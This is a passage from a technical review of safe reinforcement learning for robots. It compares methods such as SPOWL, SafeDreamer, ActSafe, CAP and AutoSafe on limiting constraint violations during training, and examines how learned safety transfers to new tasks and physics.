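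The adaptive standard partly avoids both problems. It is loose when the critic's estimates are high and becomes stricter as they fall, and it includes the cost expected after the plan. But these tests are only indirect evidence about plan length, because they changed whether the planner looked beyond its last step while keeping the plan itself at three steps. With longer plans, the planner might detect hazards in time without a critic, although Latyshev and colleagues chose short plans because predictions become less certain and planning becomes much slower as the horizon grows.

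### Learning costs from unbalanced data

Only about one step in 75 had a cost during SPOWL's training on Point Goal 1. Latyshev and colleagues attribute two results to this imbalance: the optimistic early predictions and the cost rate of a version of SPOWL that always followed its plans. That version did well at reaching goals on this task, but its cost networks learned more slowly. Their explanation is plausible and agrees with the weighting tests on SafeDreamer, in which extra weight on unsafe steps seemed to help. Neither set of experiments measured how many hazards the predictor missed.

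The same imbalance can affect rewards. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that SafeDreamer had a final return of only 0.5 on a version of Point Goal with sparse rewards. The paper attributes this to a reward predictor trained on too few rewarding steps, which left the robot overly cautious.

SPOWL trains five copies of its cost critic. Latyshev and colleagues compared three rules for combining their estimates into training targets for the critics. Taking the average worked best. Taking the lowest estimate led to dangerous violations, and taking the highest exaggerated the cost, which made the policy worse. In the policy update, the highest estimate was safer than the average overall, but on the Push task and the level 2 Goal task it reduced return without making the robot any safer. Wu and colleagues deliberately raised their cost estimates to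 correct for underestimation, so the right amount of caution seems to depend on both the method and the task.

SPOWL earned much less reward and was no safer when Latyshev and colleagues added a network to reconstruct the sensor readings. Huang and colleagues had found nearly the opposite with SafeDreamer, whose cost did not fall without reconstruction. The different inputs may explain the disagreement. SPOWL's sensor readings already include distances to nearby hazards, so the encoder has little left to extract. SafeDreamer had to locate the hazards in camera images, where reconstruction probably helped. But the two models also learn from different losses, and neither paper tested both kinds of input with and without reconstruction.

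### Switching between plans and the policy

Latyshev and colleagues also compared the full method with a version that always followed the policy and one that always followed the plan. Whether the policy or the plan worked better depended on the robot and the task. Planning helped the Point robot, whose movements are easy to predict. It was particularly useful for limiting violations when the robot had to push a box, because the model could predict the result of a bad push.

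On Doggo, the policy learned much faster than the planner, which caught up only near the end of training. The planner's cost rate was lower at first, but only because the robot could not yet control its legs well enough to go anywhere.

The switching version earned more reward than either alternative on most tasks, and its advantage was particularly large on Push. More than 60% of its actions came from plans. SafeDreamer's planners had difficulty finding a good pushing technique on the same task. Combining planning with the policy may have worked so well there because SPOWL's planner can start from the policy's own action sequences instead of finding a technique from scratch at every step.

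### Tuning, runs and training time

Latyshev and colleagues designed SPOWL and also ran the comparison. They chose its number of critics and averaging rule by testing on some of the same tasks they later used to compare methods. The main text describes no similar search for the other methods, apart from trying two limits for PPO-Lagrangian. Such a search could matter a lot, because changing one ordinary PPO setting more than doubled PPO-Lagrangian's return on a similar Push task in tests by Tomilin and colleagues.

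The baselines do not look badly broken, however. *PIGDreamer* (2025), which presents an extension of SafeDreamer, includes published scores for CPO and PPO-Lagrangian from the library that Ji and colleagues maintain, with the same limit of 25:

| Task | Method | Published: return, cost | In the SPOWL comparison: return, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Goal 1 | CPO | 23.2, 28.2 | 21.6, 25.6 |
| Car Goal 1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 13.8, 23.4 | 18.4, 30.5 |
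| Point Button 1 | CPO | 6.8, 29.8 | 1.3, 22.8 |
| Point Button 1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4.0, 28.2 | 3.7, 33.6 |

Only CPO on Button did much worse in the SPOWL comparison. Even its published return of 6.8 is below SPOWL's 10.0.

The different cost limits do not explain SPOWL's higher returns either. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had a limit of 25, which gives a robot more freedom to collect reward than SPOWL's strict limit and should have helped them earn higher returns. However, a final cost of 20 should not count against a method that was allowed 25.

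The comparison may also rest on too few runs. On Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 25 had an average cost of 21.8, with a spread of 30.8. Three runs with costs of 0, 0 and about 65 would produce those figures. If each method had only three runs, small differences in the table are weak evidence. SPOWL's lead on Point Goal 1 is more reliable, since its return of 26.9 had a spread of 0.4 and CPO's return of 19.2 had a spread of 3.0.

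Five million steps is also early in training for methods that discard their experience. Ray and colleagues trained Doggo for 100 million steps, so a return of zero after five million is weak evidence of what CPO or PPO-Lagrangian could eventually learn. On Point Goal 1, Spoor and colleagues reached a return of 22.8 at a cost of 25.5 with PPO-Lagrangian after 35 million steps. More training clearly helps, but this return was still lower than SPOWL's, and the cost was much higher. A robot that stayed at the limit of 25 for 35 million steps would accumulate 875,000 units of cost, 13 times SPOWL's total.

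SPOWL saves data but, according to Latyshev and colleagues, needs more computation than purely model-free methods, even with three-step plans and fast software. Their main text gives no training times. *PIGDreamer* reports that SafeDreamer takes 24 to 30 hours to train for two million iterations on camera images, using one high-end graphics processor. Some simulators are fast enough for a model-free method to collect hundreds of millions of steps in that time. Saving data matters more on a physical robot, but there the planner also has to finish each search before the next action is due.

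### Why SafeDreamer's scores disagree

SafeDreamer did much worse in this comparison than in its own paper. Huang and colleagues reported that it matched the reward of an unconstrained world model on Point Goal 1 from camera images, with almost no cost. In the SPOWL comparison, SafeDreamer had less than half the return of unconstrained TD-MPC2 and an average cost of 10.3.

The gap on Button is harder to explain. SafeDreamer's return there was 0.1. *PIGDreamer* reports that its extended version did not outperform SafeDreamer on this task when both learned from images. The extended version's return was 6.0 in one experiment and 9.6 in another, so SafeDreamer presumably earned a similar amount, even though images are usually harder to learn from than sensor readings.

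Several differences in the set-up could be responsible. In their own sensor-based tests, Huang and colleagues changed the readings to make them easier to predict and calculated the cost from the model's reconstruction of them. If Latyshev and colleagues used the standard readings and the learned cost predictor, SafeDreamer faced a harder problem. Huang and colleagues also recommend retuning the multiplier's settings for new safety tasks. SafeDreamer has three versions, which did well on different tasks, but the SPOWL results table has only one entry for it.

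SafeDreamer's problem on Ant was partly technical. Latyshev and colleagues explain that it could not begin collecting data because it needs episodes of more than 16 steps, and Ant's episodes can end sooner. But their table gives it a cost rate, so at least some runs must have collected data. SafeDreamer has also had mixed results on two Ant tasks from another benchmark. *PIGDreamer* lists its returns as 2.5 and 10.7, against 14.2 and 15.8 for the extended version, which had extra information from the simulator during training.

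*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* reports the same SafeDreamer scores for Point Goal 1 and Car Goal 1 as the SPOWL comparison, with the same spread between runs. Both sets of scores probably come from the same experiments, so the paper does not settle the disagreement.

In both papers, however, SafeDreamer earned more reward at a lower cost than PPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of 2 on Point Goal 1 and Car Goal 1. In the SPOWL comparison, SafeDreamer had a lower return than the model-free methods on these tasks only when their limit was 25. Both sets of experiments therefore show an advantage for a learned model under a strict limit, but the size of SPOWL's lead over SafeDreamer depends on scores that nobody seems to have reproduced independently.

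## ActSafe: limiting violations while the model is being learned

SPOWL's robot incurred most of its safety cost while it was still learning, and methods with learned models are prone to this. The model needs data about danger to predict where it lies, so a robot that never goes near a hazard may never learn where the hazard begins. If the robot knows only that the middle of a corridor is safe, it may never try a quicker route close to the wall. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that starts from behaviour that is already safe and explores outward a little at a time.

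### Widening a set of safe policies

ActSafe starts with at least one policy that meets the cost limit, perhaps from a simulator or demonstrations. It then learns a model that predicts the next state with an uncertainty range around it. Any model whose predictions stay inside this range is considered plausible. The pessimistic cost P(π) of a policy π is its highest expected cost under any plausible model. If the true dynamics lie inside the range, the policy's real expected cost cannot exceed P(π).

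A new policy π joins the safe set if some policy π′ already in the set satisfies

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

where D is an upper bound on how much the cost could rise if the robot switched from π′ to π. Suppose the limit *d* is 25, P(π′) is 15 and D is 12. The sum is 27, so π stays out. If more data then narrows the uncertainty and lowers P(π′) to 11, the sum is 23 and π joins, although the robot has never tried it.

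The robot therefore needs data that reduces the model's uncertainty. In its first phase, ActSafe ignores the task and picks the safe policy whose predicted path runs through the states where the model is most uncertain. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximising reward under the same pessimistic constraint. As and colleagues argue that a method that only follows reward can get stuck, because its objective doesn't reward widening the safe set.

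ActSafe's theory also assumes that the robot has the cost function from the start. The robot has to learn how its actions move it, but not that hitting the wall is forbidden. SAVED similarly relies on a safety test that a person supplies.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays at or below *d* in every training episode. They also prove that after a finite number of episodes the return comes within ε of the best policy that a given number of expansions can reach. A better policy that lies beyond a band of unsafe ones may stay out of reach. The proof assumes the following:

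- The reward and cost functions are known and bounded, and the robot observes its full state.
- Small changes in state or action cause only small changes in the next state and the cost, and every policy is continuous.
- Random disturbances are independent draws from one bell curve.
- At least one starting policy is safe.
- The dynamics belong to a family of smooth functions (a reproducing kernel Hilbert space) and have limited complexity. A Gaussian process then gives uncertainty ranges that contain the truth with high probability.

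The second assumption rules out the usual benchmark cost, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard. The theorem also gives only a weak guarantee on learning speed, because the number of episodes it requires grows with at least the sixth power of episode length. Doubling the length therefore multiplies that number by at least 64. D is also very conservative. With 1,000 steps, a maximum cost of 1 and a limit of 25, two policies can count as neighbours only if their actions shift the next state, on average, by at most 0.0025% of the standard deviation of the noise.

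The deep-learning version keeps the ideas and gives up most of the assumptions:

| In the theory | In the version for camera images |
|---|---|
| A Gaussian process with reliable uncertainty ranges | An ensemble of neural world models, whose disagreement stands in for uncertainty |
| The worst cost over all plausible models | Predicted cost plus disagreement times a hand-tuned weight |
| An explicit safe set that grows through D | Any policy whose pessimistic cost is within the limit |
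| A safe starting policy | 200,000 warm-up steps with no safety requirement |
| Full knowledge of the state | Camera images |

ActSafe's largest concession on safety is its warm-up, which takes 200 episodes, or 4% of the training steps. As and colleagues consider it impractical to keep a randomly initialised network safe without prior knowledge, and suggest that the robot could collect the warm-up data under supervision. A robot that spent 5% of the warm-up in hazards would incur 10,000 units of cost, none of which would be counted.

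### A barrier instead of a multiplier

A Lagrangian method usually has to exceed the limit before its penalty rises. ActSafe instead uses LB-SGD, an optimiser from Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, whose penalty grows as cost approaches the limit from below. For one constraint, the policy update maximises

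J_R + η ln(d − P)

where J_R is expected return, P is pessimistic cost and η is a small positive number. Differentiating shows that one more unit of cost counts as η/(d − P) units of lost return. This fraction does the work of a Lagrange multiplier, but it depends on the current distance from the limit and has no memory of past violations. With η at 1 and *d* at 25:

| Pessimistic cost | Distance from the limit | Weight on one more unit of cost |
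|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 24 | 1 | 1 |
| 24.9 | 0.1 | 10 |

A large update could still jump over the barrier, so LB-SGD also limits each step to at most half the remaining distance to the limit. If the current policy has a cost of 15 and the limit is 25, the next policy's cost can be at most 20 and the one after that at most 22.5, so the cost never reaches 25. To calculate a safe step, the optimiser needs a bound on how sharply the slope of the cost can change and a starting point strictly inside the limit.

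The logarithm is undefined once cost reaches the limit. The limit therefore cannot be zero, because cost is never negative and so could never fall below it. A designer who wants no violations has to allow a small positive cost or use another method.

Noise is also a problem near the limit. If the true distance is 1 and the estimate is off by up to 0.5 either way, the weight can be anywhere from 0.67 to 2. At a distance of 10, the same error barely changes the weight. In the error bound of Usmanova and colleagues, the term that dominates near the limit grows with the inverse square of the distance, so halving the distance takes about 16 times as many measurements for the same accuracy. ActSafe can take those measurements inside its world model, but the model's errors then bias them. LB-SGD's proof requires such bias to be limited, and ActSafe acknowledges that it cannot formally meet the proof's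 conditions.

Even under ideal conditions, the barrier method may stop at a mediocre policy. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) points out that the original analysis, applied to policy learning, would guarantee only an approximately stationary point, where small changes to the policy bring little improvement.

*Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) had already combined the barrier with a pessimistic world model in a method called CERL, but without directed exploration. The tests covered three Point robot tasks with extra obstacles, a limit of 25 and five seeds. Only CERL stayed within the limit throughout training, while CPO and LAMBDA (the earlier world-model method with an augmented Lagrangian) took about 1.5 million steps to meet it. LAMBDA finished slightly ahead on the Goal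 task.

### Pendulum and cart-pole experiments

The experiments closest to the theory used a Gaussian process and two small simulated systems. A pendulum incurred a cost for swinging faster than a set speed, with a cost limit of zero. A cart carrying a pole incurred a cost for moving more than 0.5 from the centre. Each method explored for ten episodes and then used its model to plan how to swing the pole upright.

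As and colleagues compared ActSafe with a copy that used the model's average prediction, and with OPAX, a method that explores uncertain states without regard to safety. ActSafe incurred no cost during exploration, but both alternatives did. Since the copy differed only in its lack of pessimism, this is good evidence that pessimism prevented the violations. Pessimism also lowered the final return. These runs don't test the barrier, because this version instead subtracted a large fixed penalty for predicted cost above the limit.

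### Safety Gym experiments

In the tests with camera images, As and colleagues trained the Point robot on Goal, Button and Push for five million steps, with a limit of 25 and ten seeds. They compared ActSafe with CPO, LAMBDA and the version of SafeDreamer that trains on imagined runs, and gave every method the same warm-up. ActSafe exceeded the limit far less than the others on all three tasks, and its return was slightly below LAMBDA's. On Doggo, it again stayed safe, and its return was moderately lower than LAMBDA's. All the methods failed on Doggo's Push task.

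In the ActSafe experiments, SafeDreamer generally did worse than both ActSafe and LAMBDA on the Point tasks, although it beat LAMBDA in its own paper. The results are hard to reconcile because the two papers used different cost limits and the ActSafe experiments fixed the ratio of training updates to robot steps.

In another test, As and colleagues replaced the barrier with LAMBDA's augmented Lagrangian and kept the rest of ActSafe, including the warm-up. The Lagrangian version exceeded the limit during training, while the barrier version stayed within it but achieved a slightly lower return. Because only the way of enforcing the limit changed, this result deserves more weight than the comparison with SafeDreamer.

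"Safe" here still means an average cost of at most 25. Over the 4.8 million steps after the warm-up, that limit would allow 120,000 violating steps, nearly twice SPOWL's total on its version of Point Goal. ActSafe's actual total may have been much lower, but As and colleagues plot the average cost over time and do not report totals.

### Sparse rewards, and what safety costs

Directed exploration should matter most when reward gives little guidance, so As and colleagues also made the rewards sparse. On Button, the robot earned a point only within 0.1 of the target. On Goal, it earned credit for progress only when already near the target, and on Push, it earned credit for approaching the box only when already close to it. The researchers compared ActSafe with a greedy version that collected data by following the task reward alone. ActSafe earned much more reward on all three tasks and broke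 the limit once, on Goal.

The result was the same on a cart-pole task with sparse rewards, a penalty for large actions and a limit of 100. Greedy and random exploration learned nothing useful. A version that added uncertainty to the task reward as a bonus learned, but ActSafe did better.

The constraint can even speed up learning. On this task, ActSafe learned a good policy after a million exploration steps, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. As and colleagues explain that ActSafe had a smaller region to explore, and the rewarding states lay inside it. If the best route runs outside the region that seems safe, the constraint would probably slow learning.

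A drawback of ActSafe's first phase is that the robot explores without trying to do its task. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with ActSafe, criticises it for this. Its own method, SOOPER, pursues the task from the start and keeps a cautious policy in reserve. At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. With a limit of 25 and a cost so far of 10, the action goes ahead if the estimate is 12, but the cautious policy takes over if the estimate is 16.

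SOOPER trains its main policy in a learned model, where a run ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. The final reward is a low estimate of what the cautious policy would collect from there, so the main policy learns to avoid a takeover when it can do better itself. Wendl and colleagues prove that the cost limit holds throughout training and bound the total reward lost while learning. The proof again requires reliable uncertainty estimates and a cautious policy that is safe under every model plausible at the start.

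### Raising predicted cost where the model is uncertain

*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Ma and colleagues, had used pessimism in a simpler way in 2021. Their method, CAP, replaces the predicted cost of each step with

c(s, a) + κu(s, a)

where *u* is the model's uncertainty and κ controls how much it counts. A planner then looks for actions whose inflated cost stays within the limit. If a plan has a predicted cost of 10 and a total uncertainty of 30, its inflated cost is 16 when κ is 0.2 and 25 when κ is 0.5.

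After each episode, CAP adjusts κ by the rule

κ ← max(0, κ + α(measured cost − d))

where α is a step size. This looks like the update of a Lagrange multiplier, but κ multiplies uncertainty instead of cost. Under a limit of zero, κ can never fall, just like a multiplier. The extra cost can still shrink, though, because *u* falls as the model improves.

Ma and colleagues prove that every policy during training is safe with high probability if there are finitely many states and the uncertainty *u* is large enough. They acknowledge that their formula for *u* is too conservative to use. In their own test, a grid of 64 squares with four actions, the formula at 95% confidence gives an uncertainty above 1, the largest possible model error, until the robot has tried an action about 107 times in the same square. The experiment collected only 15,000 samples, an average of about 59 for each pair of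 square and action. CAP had no violations in 100 random grids, but it used the adjustable κ, which the proof does not cover.

The larger experiments compare CAP with fixed values of κ, using the same model and planner. HalfCheetah had a speed limit of 152 per episode, and a racing car had to avoid skidding altogether.

| κ | HalfCheetah: return, cost, violating episodes out of 100 | Racing car: return, cost, violating episodes out of 200 |
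|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588, 198.1, 80 | 26.9, 9.3, 184 |
| 0.1 | 1,774, 179.9, 70 | 35.4, 2.3, 149 |
| 1 | 1,093, 111.5, 0 | 6.2, 0.4, 30 |
| 10 | −37, 5.4, 0 | 1.0, 0.4, 52 |
| Adaptive | 1,456, 144.3, 1.7 | 21.7, 0.4, 93 |

Adding uncertainty to the cost made the robots safer. The adaptive rule was not the safest setting on either task, but it gave a good compromise without a search over κ. On HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian took a million steps, ten times as many as CAP, to reach a similar return, and it violated the constraint in 108 episodes along the way.

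On the racing task, CAP had fewer violating episodes than FOCOPS largely because it trained for less time. FOCOPS reached a similar return after a million steps, with violations in 581 episodes, or 58% of its total, compared with 47% for CAP.

CAP also measured uncertainty differently in the two tasks. For the car, it used the disagreement within an ensemble. For HalfCheetah, it used the largest spread that any one network predicted for the next state. Chua and colleagues had warned against trusting this kind of estimate in unfamiliar states.

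### Blending with a backup controller

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, start from a controller that engineers have already proved safe within a certain region. Like the shields and recovery policies in earlier sections, their method, AutoSafe, relies on this controller near danger. But it blends the controller's action with the learned policy's action instead of switching abruptly:

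action = (1 − w) × learned action + w × backup action

w = (exp(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (exp(p) − 1)

The safety margin *m* is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its edge, and training adjusts *p* along with the policy. When *p* is 1, the backup has a weight *w* of 0.38 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.71 at a margin of 0.2. When *p* is 5, the weights are 0.08 and 0.36, so the backup steps in later. The backup takes over completely at the edge. Blending also reduces random exploration near danger, since the learned policy's noise shrinks by the same factor, 1 − *w*.

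Switching abruptly to the backup controller hinders learning because the robot does the same thing whatever the learned policy proposes, so the policy gets little information about how to improve. Cao and colleagues tested this on a cart whose task was to stop at one point while its backup controller steered towards another. The rate of interventions stopped falling after about 20,000 steps with abrupt switching, whereas with blending the policy relied on the backup less and less.

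They then compared AutoSafe with other methods on four simulated tasks, with five seeds each. All the methods below learn without a dynamics model, but the last two have a backup controller that engineers derived from such a model.

| Method | Cart and pole: return, violations | Insulin control: return, violations | Quadrotor: return, violations | Four-legged robot: return, violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
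| SAC, no constraint | 478.6, 74 | −155.0, 24 | 0.6, 2,437 | 601.5, 1,896 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 474.9, 99 | −192.6, 24 | 0.0, 262,756 | 17.9, 17,825 |
| Abrupt switch to the backup | 384.5, 0 | −124.0, 0 | 17.5, 50 | 1,880.5, 0.2 |
| AutoSafe | 477.7, 0 | −131.2, 0 | 740.8, 0 | 2,015.2, 0 |

Most of the safety comes from the backup controller, since abrupt switching also had almost no violations on three of the four tasks. Blending made a large difference on the quadrotor. On the four-legged robot, AutoSafe's lead in return is only about a third of its standard error. Cao and colleagues also trained AutoSafe on a physical cart and pole, and in three runs it improved while operating safely.

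### What each method needs in advance

| Method | Needed before training | How violations can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| ActSafe, in theory | A safe starting policy, a known cost function and reliable uncertainty | The limit covers only average cost, and the uncertainty range can fail with a small probability |
| ActSafe, with images | 200,000 warm-up steps | The warm-up itself, and errors that the whole ensemble shares |
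| SOOPER | A cautious policy that is safe under every plausible model, and reliable uncertainty | The range of plausible models leaves out the real one |
| CAP | An uncertainty estimate that grows with the model's error | κ starts too low and rises only after cost exceeds the limit |
| AutoSafe | A backup controller and the region where it is safe | The engineers' model of the system is wrong |

Checking that a starting policy is safe is fairly easy when the limit is 25, but much harder when violations must be rare. Ruling out a violation rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 episodes without a violation, and any failure during the check is itself a real violation.

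Uncertainty estimates are easier to obtain but less reliable. ActSafe measures its ensemble's disagreement about the next state, but a robot can accurately predict its motion across a patch of floor without knowing that the patch is a hazard. The disagreement would then be low, and the pessimistic cost would hardly rise. The Gaussian-process experiments avoided this problem by supplying the cost function, but a robot that learns the cost from camera images could face it whenever its early data contains few violations.

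A backup controller gives the strongest protection but requires the most knowledge of the system. Engineers can derive one for a cart-pole or a quadrotor from the equations of motion. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a poor model of the system can limit what the robot learns, and that the safety mechanism may need to be adapted during operation when obstacles move.

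## Transfer of learned safety to new tasks, robots and the real world

A robot can make its mistakes where they do little harm if the safety it learns there transfers to other settings. Knight and Achiam (2020), in *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, described a plan to train a safe, general policy in a low-stakes environment and then move it to a high-stakes one without breaking the constraints. Whether this works depends on how the two environments differ and which learned parts the robot keeps.

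Up to five parts of a trained system may be worth keeping. These include the policy, the multiplier and the cost critic. A model-based method also has a dynamics model, which predicts how the robot and its surroundings move, and a cost predictor, which estimates whether a state is a violation. The table lists what one would expect from each part before looking at any experiments.

| What changes | Policy | Multiplier | Cost critic | Dynamics model | Cost predictor |
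|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A starting point | Only if rewards keep their scale | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Hazard layout | Yes, if it senses hazards | A first guess | Partly | Mostly | Yes, if the hazards look familiar |
| Robot body | Rarely | No | Rarely | No | Partly |
| Definition of a violation | A starting point | No | No | Yes | No |
| Simulation to hardware | A starting point | A first guess | Partly | After correction with real data | Only if the sensors match |

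The cost critic is less reusable than it looks because it estimates the future cost of following the old policy. Its estimates can be wrong when the robot heads somewhere else, even if the hazards haven't moved.

Transferring to a new body is a more basic problem because the network may not fit. In CRAX, a network built for the Point robot, which has 62 inputs and two controls, doesn't fit the four-legged Ant, which has 27 inputs and eight controls. The safety rule can also change with the body. On level 1 of the Velocity task, Tomilin and colleagues set the speed limit at 2.62 metres per second for Ant and 0.74 for the one-legged Hopper. None of the experiments below transfers learned safety from one body to another.

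### A multiplier in a task with larger rewards

Suppose a robot trained with a multiplier of 2 and earned a reward of 0.5 for each step of progress. A step through a hazard then had a penalised reward of 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so the robot went around. In the new task, every reward is ten times larger. The same step now has a penalised reward of 5 − 2 = 3, so the robot gains by driving through the hazard. The multiplier would have to be 20 to penalise violations as strongly, relative to reward, as it did before.

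Automatic updates would eventually raise the Lagrange multiplier from 2 to 20. If the cost per episode stays 30 above the limit and the step size is 0.01, each update adds 0.3, so the increase takes 60 updates. With 20 episodes per update, the robot would accumulate 36,000 units of cost above the limit in that time.

Spoor and colleagues avoided this problem by rescaling the two parts of each update, but their best fixed multiplier still varied widely between tasks, so a multiplier from an old task is only a first guess for a new one. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (2022) estimates a new multiplier for the target task. It also uses successor features, which record what the robot will encounter under each old policy separately from the reward for each thing. When only the rewards change, the robot can re-evaluate its old policies without running them again. In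 simulated tests, the method visited unsafe states less often than the alternatives.

### Why a model might transfer better, and why it might not

The argument for transferring a dynamics model is that physics doesn't depend on the task. A policy mixes knowledge of how the robot moves with knowledge of where it should go, and the two are hard to separate. A dynamics model contains mainly knowledge of how the robot moves, so a planner can reuse it immediately for a new goal if it can compute the reward.

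This argument covers only motion, but safety also depends on the cost predictor. If that network learned that blue circles are dangerous, nothing in that training would lead it to rate an unfamiliar red box as dangerous. With SAVED, a person can replace the safety test, but a model that learned cost from examples needs new examples.

The dynamics model can also be wrong about dangerous states, because a safe policy collects little data on them, and a new task may lead the robot into those states. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that the problem gets worse because errors accumulate over an imagined run and optimisation favours actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically.

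When a planner considers many candidate plans, a dangerous one can easily pass the safety check even if the cost predictor is good. Suppose 100 candidates cut through a new kind of hazard, and the predictor wrongly passes each one with a probability of 2%. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous plan passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The planner may well choose that plan, since cutting through the hazard is also faster.

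Wang and colleagues add that a compressed state can predict reward well enough but lack information the robot needs to choose safely. Changing the definition of a violation could expose this gap. If the old rule concerned only position, the model may have discarded information about speed or posture that the new rule depends on.

A cost critic has the same trouble as a model with unfamiliar hazards and states. Unlike a model, it also can't be split into a part that still applies and a part that doesn't. Models therefore seem to have a real advantage when the goal changes, but a much weaker one when the hazards change.

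### Reusing a safety critic on harder tasks

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced SQRL and included an early test of transfer without a dynamics model. In a setting where failures are acceptable, the robot first learns an easier task and trains its safety critic. On the new task, it starts from the old policy and uses the critic to reject risky actions, as in the Recovery RL experiments. If every sampled action looks too risky, it takes the least risky one.

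They tested three kinds of simulated robot:

- A point had to reach a goal either across a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer, safer route.
- A four-legged robot learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second, then had to reach 0.4. In a variant, the friction under its feet rose by 25% instead.
- A five-fingered hand learned to turn a cube by 90 degrees, then had to turn it by 135.

During training on the new task, the point fell into the lava in about 1% of episodes. The walking robot fell in about 5%, roughly a third as often as one trained by ordinary SAC in the same two phases but without a safety critic. SQRL dropped the cube less often than the other methods, including CPO, but SAC performed the task better. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the safety policy in this task as overly cautious.

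The critic's short horizon probably helped. With the default discount of 0.7 and risk threshold of 0.1, even when an action makes failure certain, the critic blocks it only if the failure is at most six steps away. Whether a robot is about to topple depends more on its balance than on its target speed, so what the critic learned should still apply when the goal changes. The predictions of a critic with a horizon of hundreds of steps would depend much more on where the robot was going.

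The paper also proves that every policy during the second phase is safe, but the proof assumes that the old data cover all the states and actions the robot will meet in the new task. The dynamics model has the same weakness. The experiments changed speed, friction and rotation by only 25% to 50%, so the new tasks remained similar to those in the old data. In a further test on the walking robot, continuing to train the critic on the new task raised the reward considerably, because it made an overly pessimistic critic more accurate.

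### Changes in mass and friction

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, changed the goal and the physics together. They first trained a "guide", a policy with no goal that was rewarded for moving around and had to stay within a cost limit. In some versions, they disturbed the guide's actions during training with random noise or an adversary designed to raise the cost.

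The guide then helped a "student" learn to reach a target. The student controlled the robot until the first violation in an episode, when the guide took over. The student also earned a bonus for imitating the guide. This bonus was weighted by the Lagrange multiplier, so it mattered most while the safety cost was too high.

In theory, a guide that is safe under all physics within a distance δ of the training physics is also safe on a new task whose physics lie within that distance. The new task must also have the same actions and a cost limit at least as loose, and its extra observations must not affect safety. In practice nobody knows δ, because a formula linking it to the amount of noise exists only for special cases.

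The tests used Safety-Gymnasium's Point robot on three layouts, with mass and friction each set to eight values between 0.5 and 1.5 times the original, for 64 combinations. The table shows the guide's cost on two of the layouts, before any student was involved.

| Noise in the guide's training | One hazard: average cost, worst cost | Eight hazards and eight vases: average cost, worst cost |
|---|---|---|
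| None | 316.7, 805.1 | 89.3, 536.9 |
| 0.12 | 438.1, 873.5 | 34.2, 89.7 |
| 0.23 | 0.2, 2.3 | 126.5, 286.2 |
| 0.29 | 0.1, 3.2 | 168.2, 859.0 |

Noise could make the guide almost unaffected by changes in physics, or make it worse. The table shows how badly a policy can fail after a change in mass and friction, but Zubia and colleagues warn that each row comes from a single batch of guides, so it can't show which amount of noise is best.

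A robust guide was not always a good teacher. On the one-hazard layout, the guide with noise of 0.29 committed almost no violations by itself. But when it guided a student that sampled actions from its policy, the student's cost in the first round of training was only 19% lower on average than without a guide, and 195% higher in the worst case. The paper's explanation is that a policy that does nothing is safe everywhere but teaches the student nothing. The switching rule may also contribute, because the guide takes over after a violation, often inside a hazard, and a guide that always avoided hazards has had little practice leaving one.

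The most encouraging result came from the five-hazard layout when the robot was 1.5 times as heavy and friction was halved. The student with a robust guide was almost completely safe from the start, unlike the student with an ordinary guide. This was one of 64 combinations, chosen because it looked the hardest.

Mass and friction values in a simulator only approximate those of the real robot. *SPiDR* (2025), on transfer to real robots, finds that training across randomly varied simulators alone is prone to unsafe behaviour, and instead makes the training pessimistic about cost. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) addresses a related problem, where a policy that is safe on a simplified model of a machine violates the constraint on the full machine.

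### Curriculum and transfer in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues tested two ways to prepare a robot for the hardest level of four tasks. With a curriculum, the robot trained on levels 1, 2 and 3 in turn, with a third of the steps on each. In what they call safety transfer, ordinary PPO trained on level 3 without a constraint for half the steps, and a constrained method then continued training from its policy. Safety transfer kept the task the same and added a constraint, so it resembles a change in the definition of a violation.

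| Task | What the curriculum changed | Effect of the curriculum | Effect of starting from unconstrained PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | Number and type of hazards | No improvement | No improvement |
| Reacher Reach | Hazards, from 4 to 10 | Better for all methods except PID control | All methods except FOCOPS broke the limit |
| Walker Pathway | Gaps between hazards, from up to 6 metres to up to 2 | Better | Better |
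| Humanoid Height | Height limit, from 1.3 metres to 1.0 | Better | No improvement |

The curriculum helped both when the hazards became denser and when the rule became stricter, so neither change was clearly easier. On Pathway, policies trained directly used little of their cost allowance, while the robots that started from PPO used more.

Starting from an unconstrained policy helped only on Pathway, which may be because PPO's cost there was already closest to the limit of 25. After full training on level 3, PPO's cost was 37 on Pathway, 54 on Height, 106 on Reach and 193 on Goal. Four tasks are too few to confirm this explanation, but it makes sense that a small correction is easier to learn than a new route. The approach suits only a simulator, since the robot spends half its training without safety constraints.

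### Fine-tuning a safe world model

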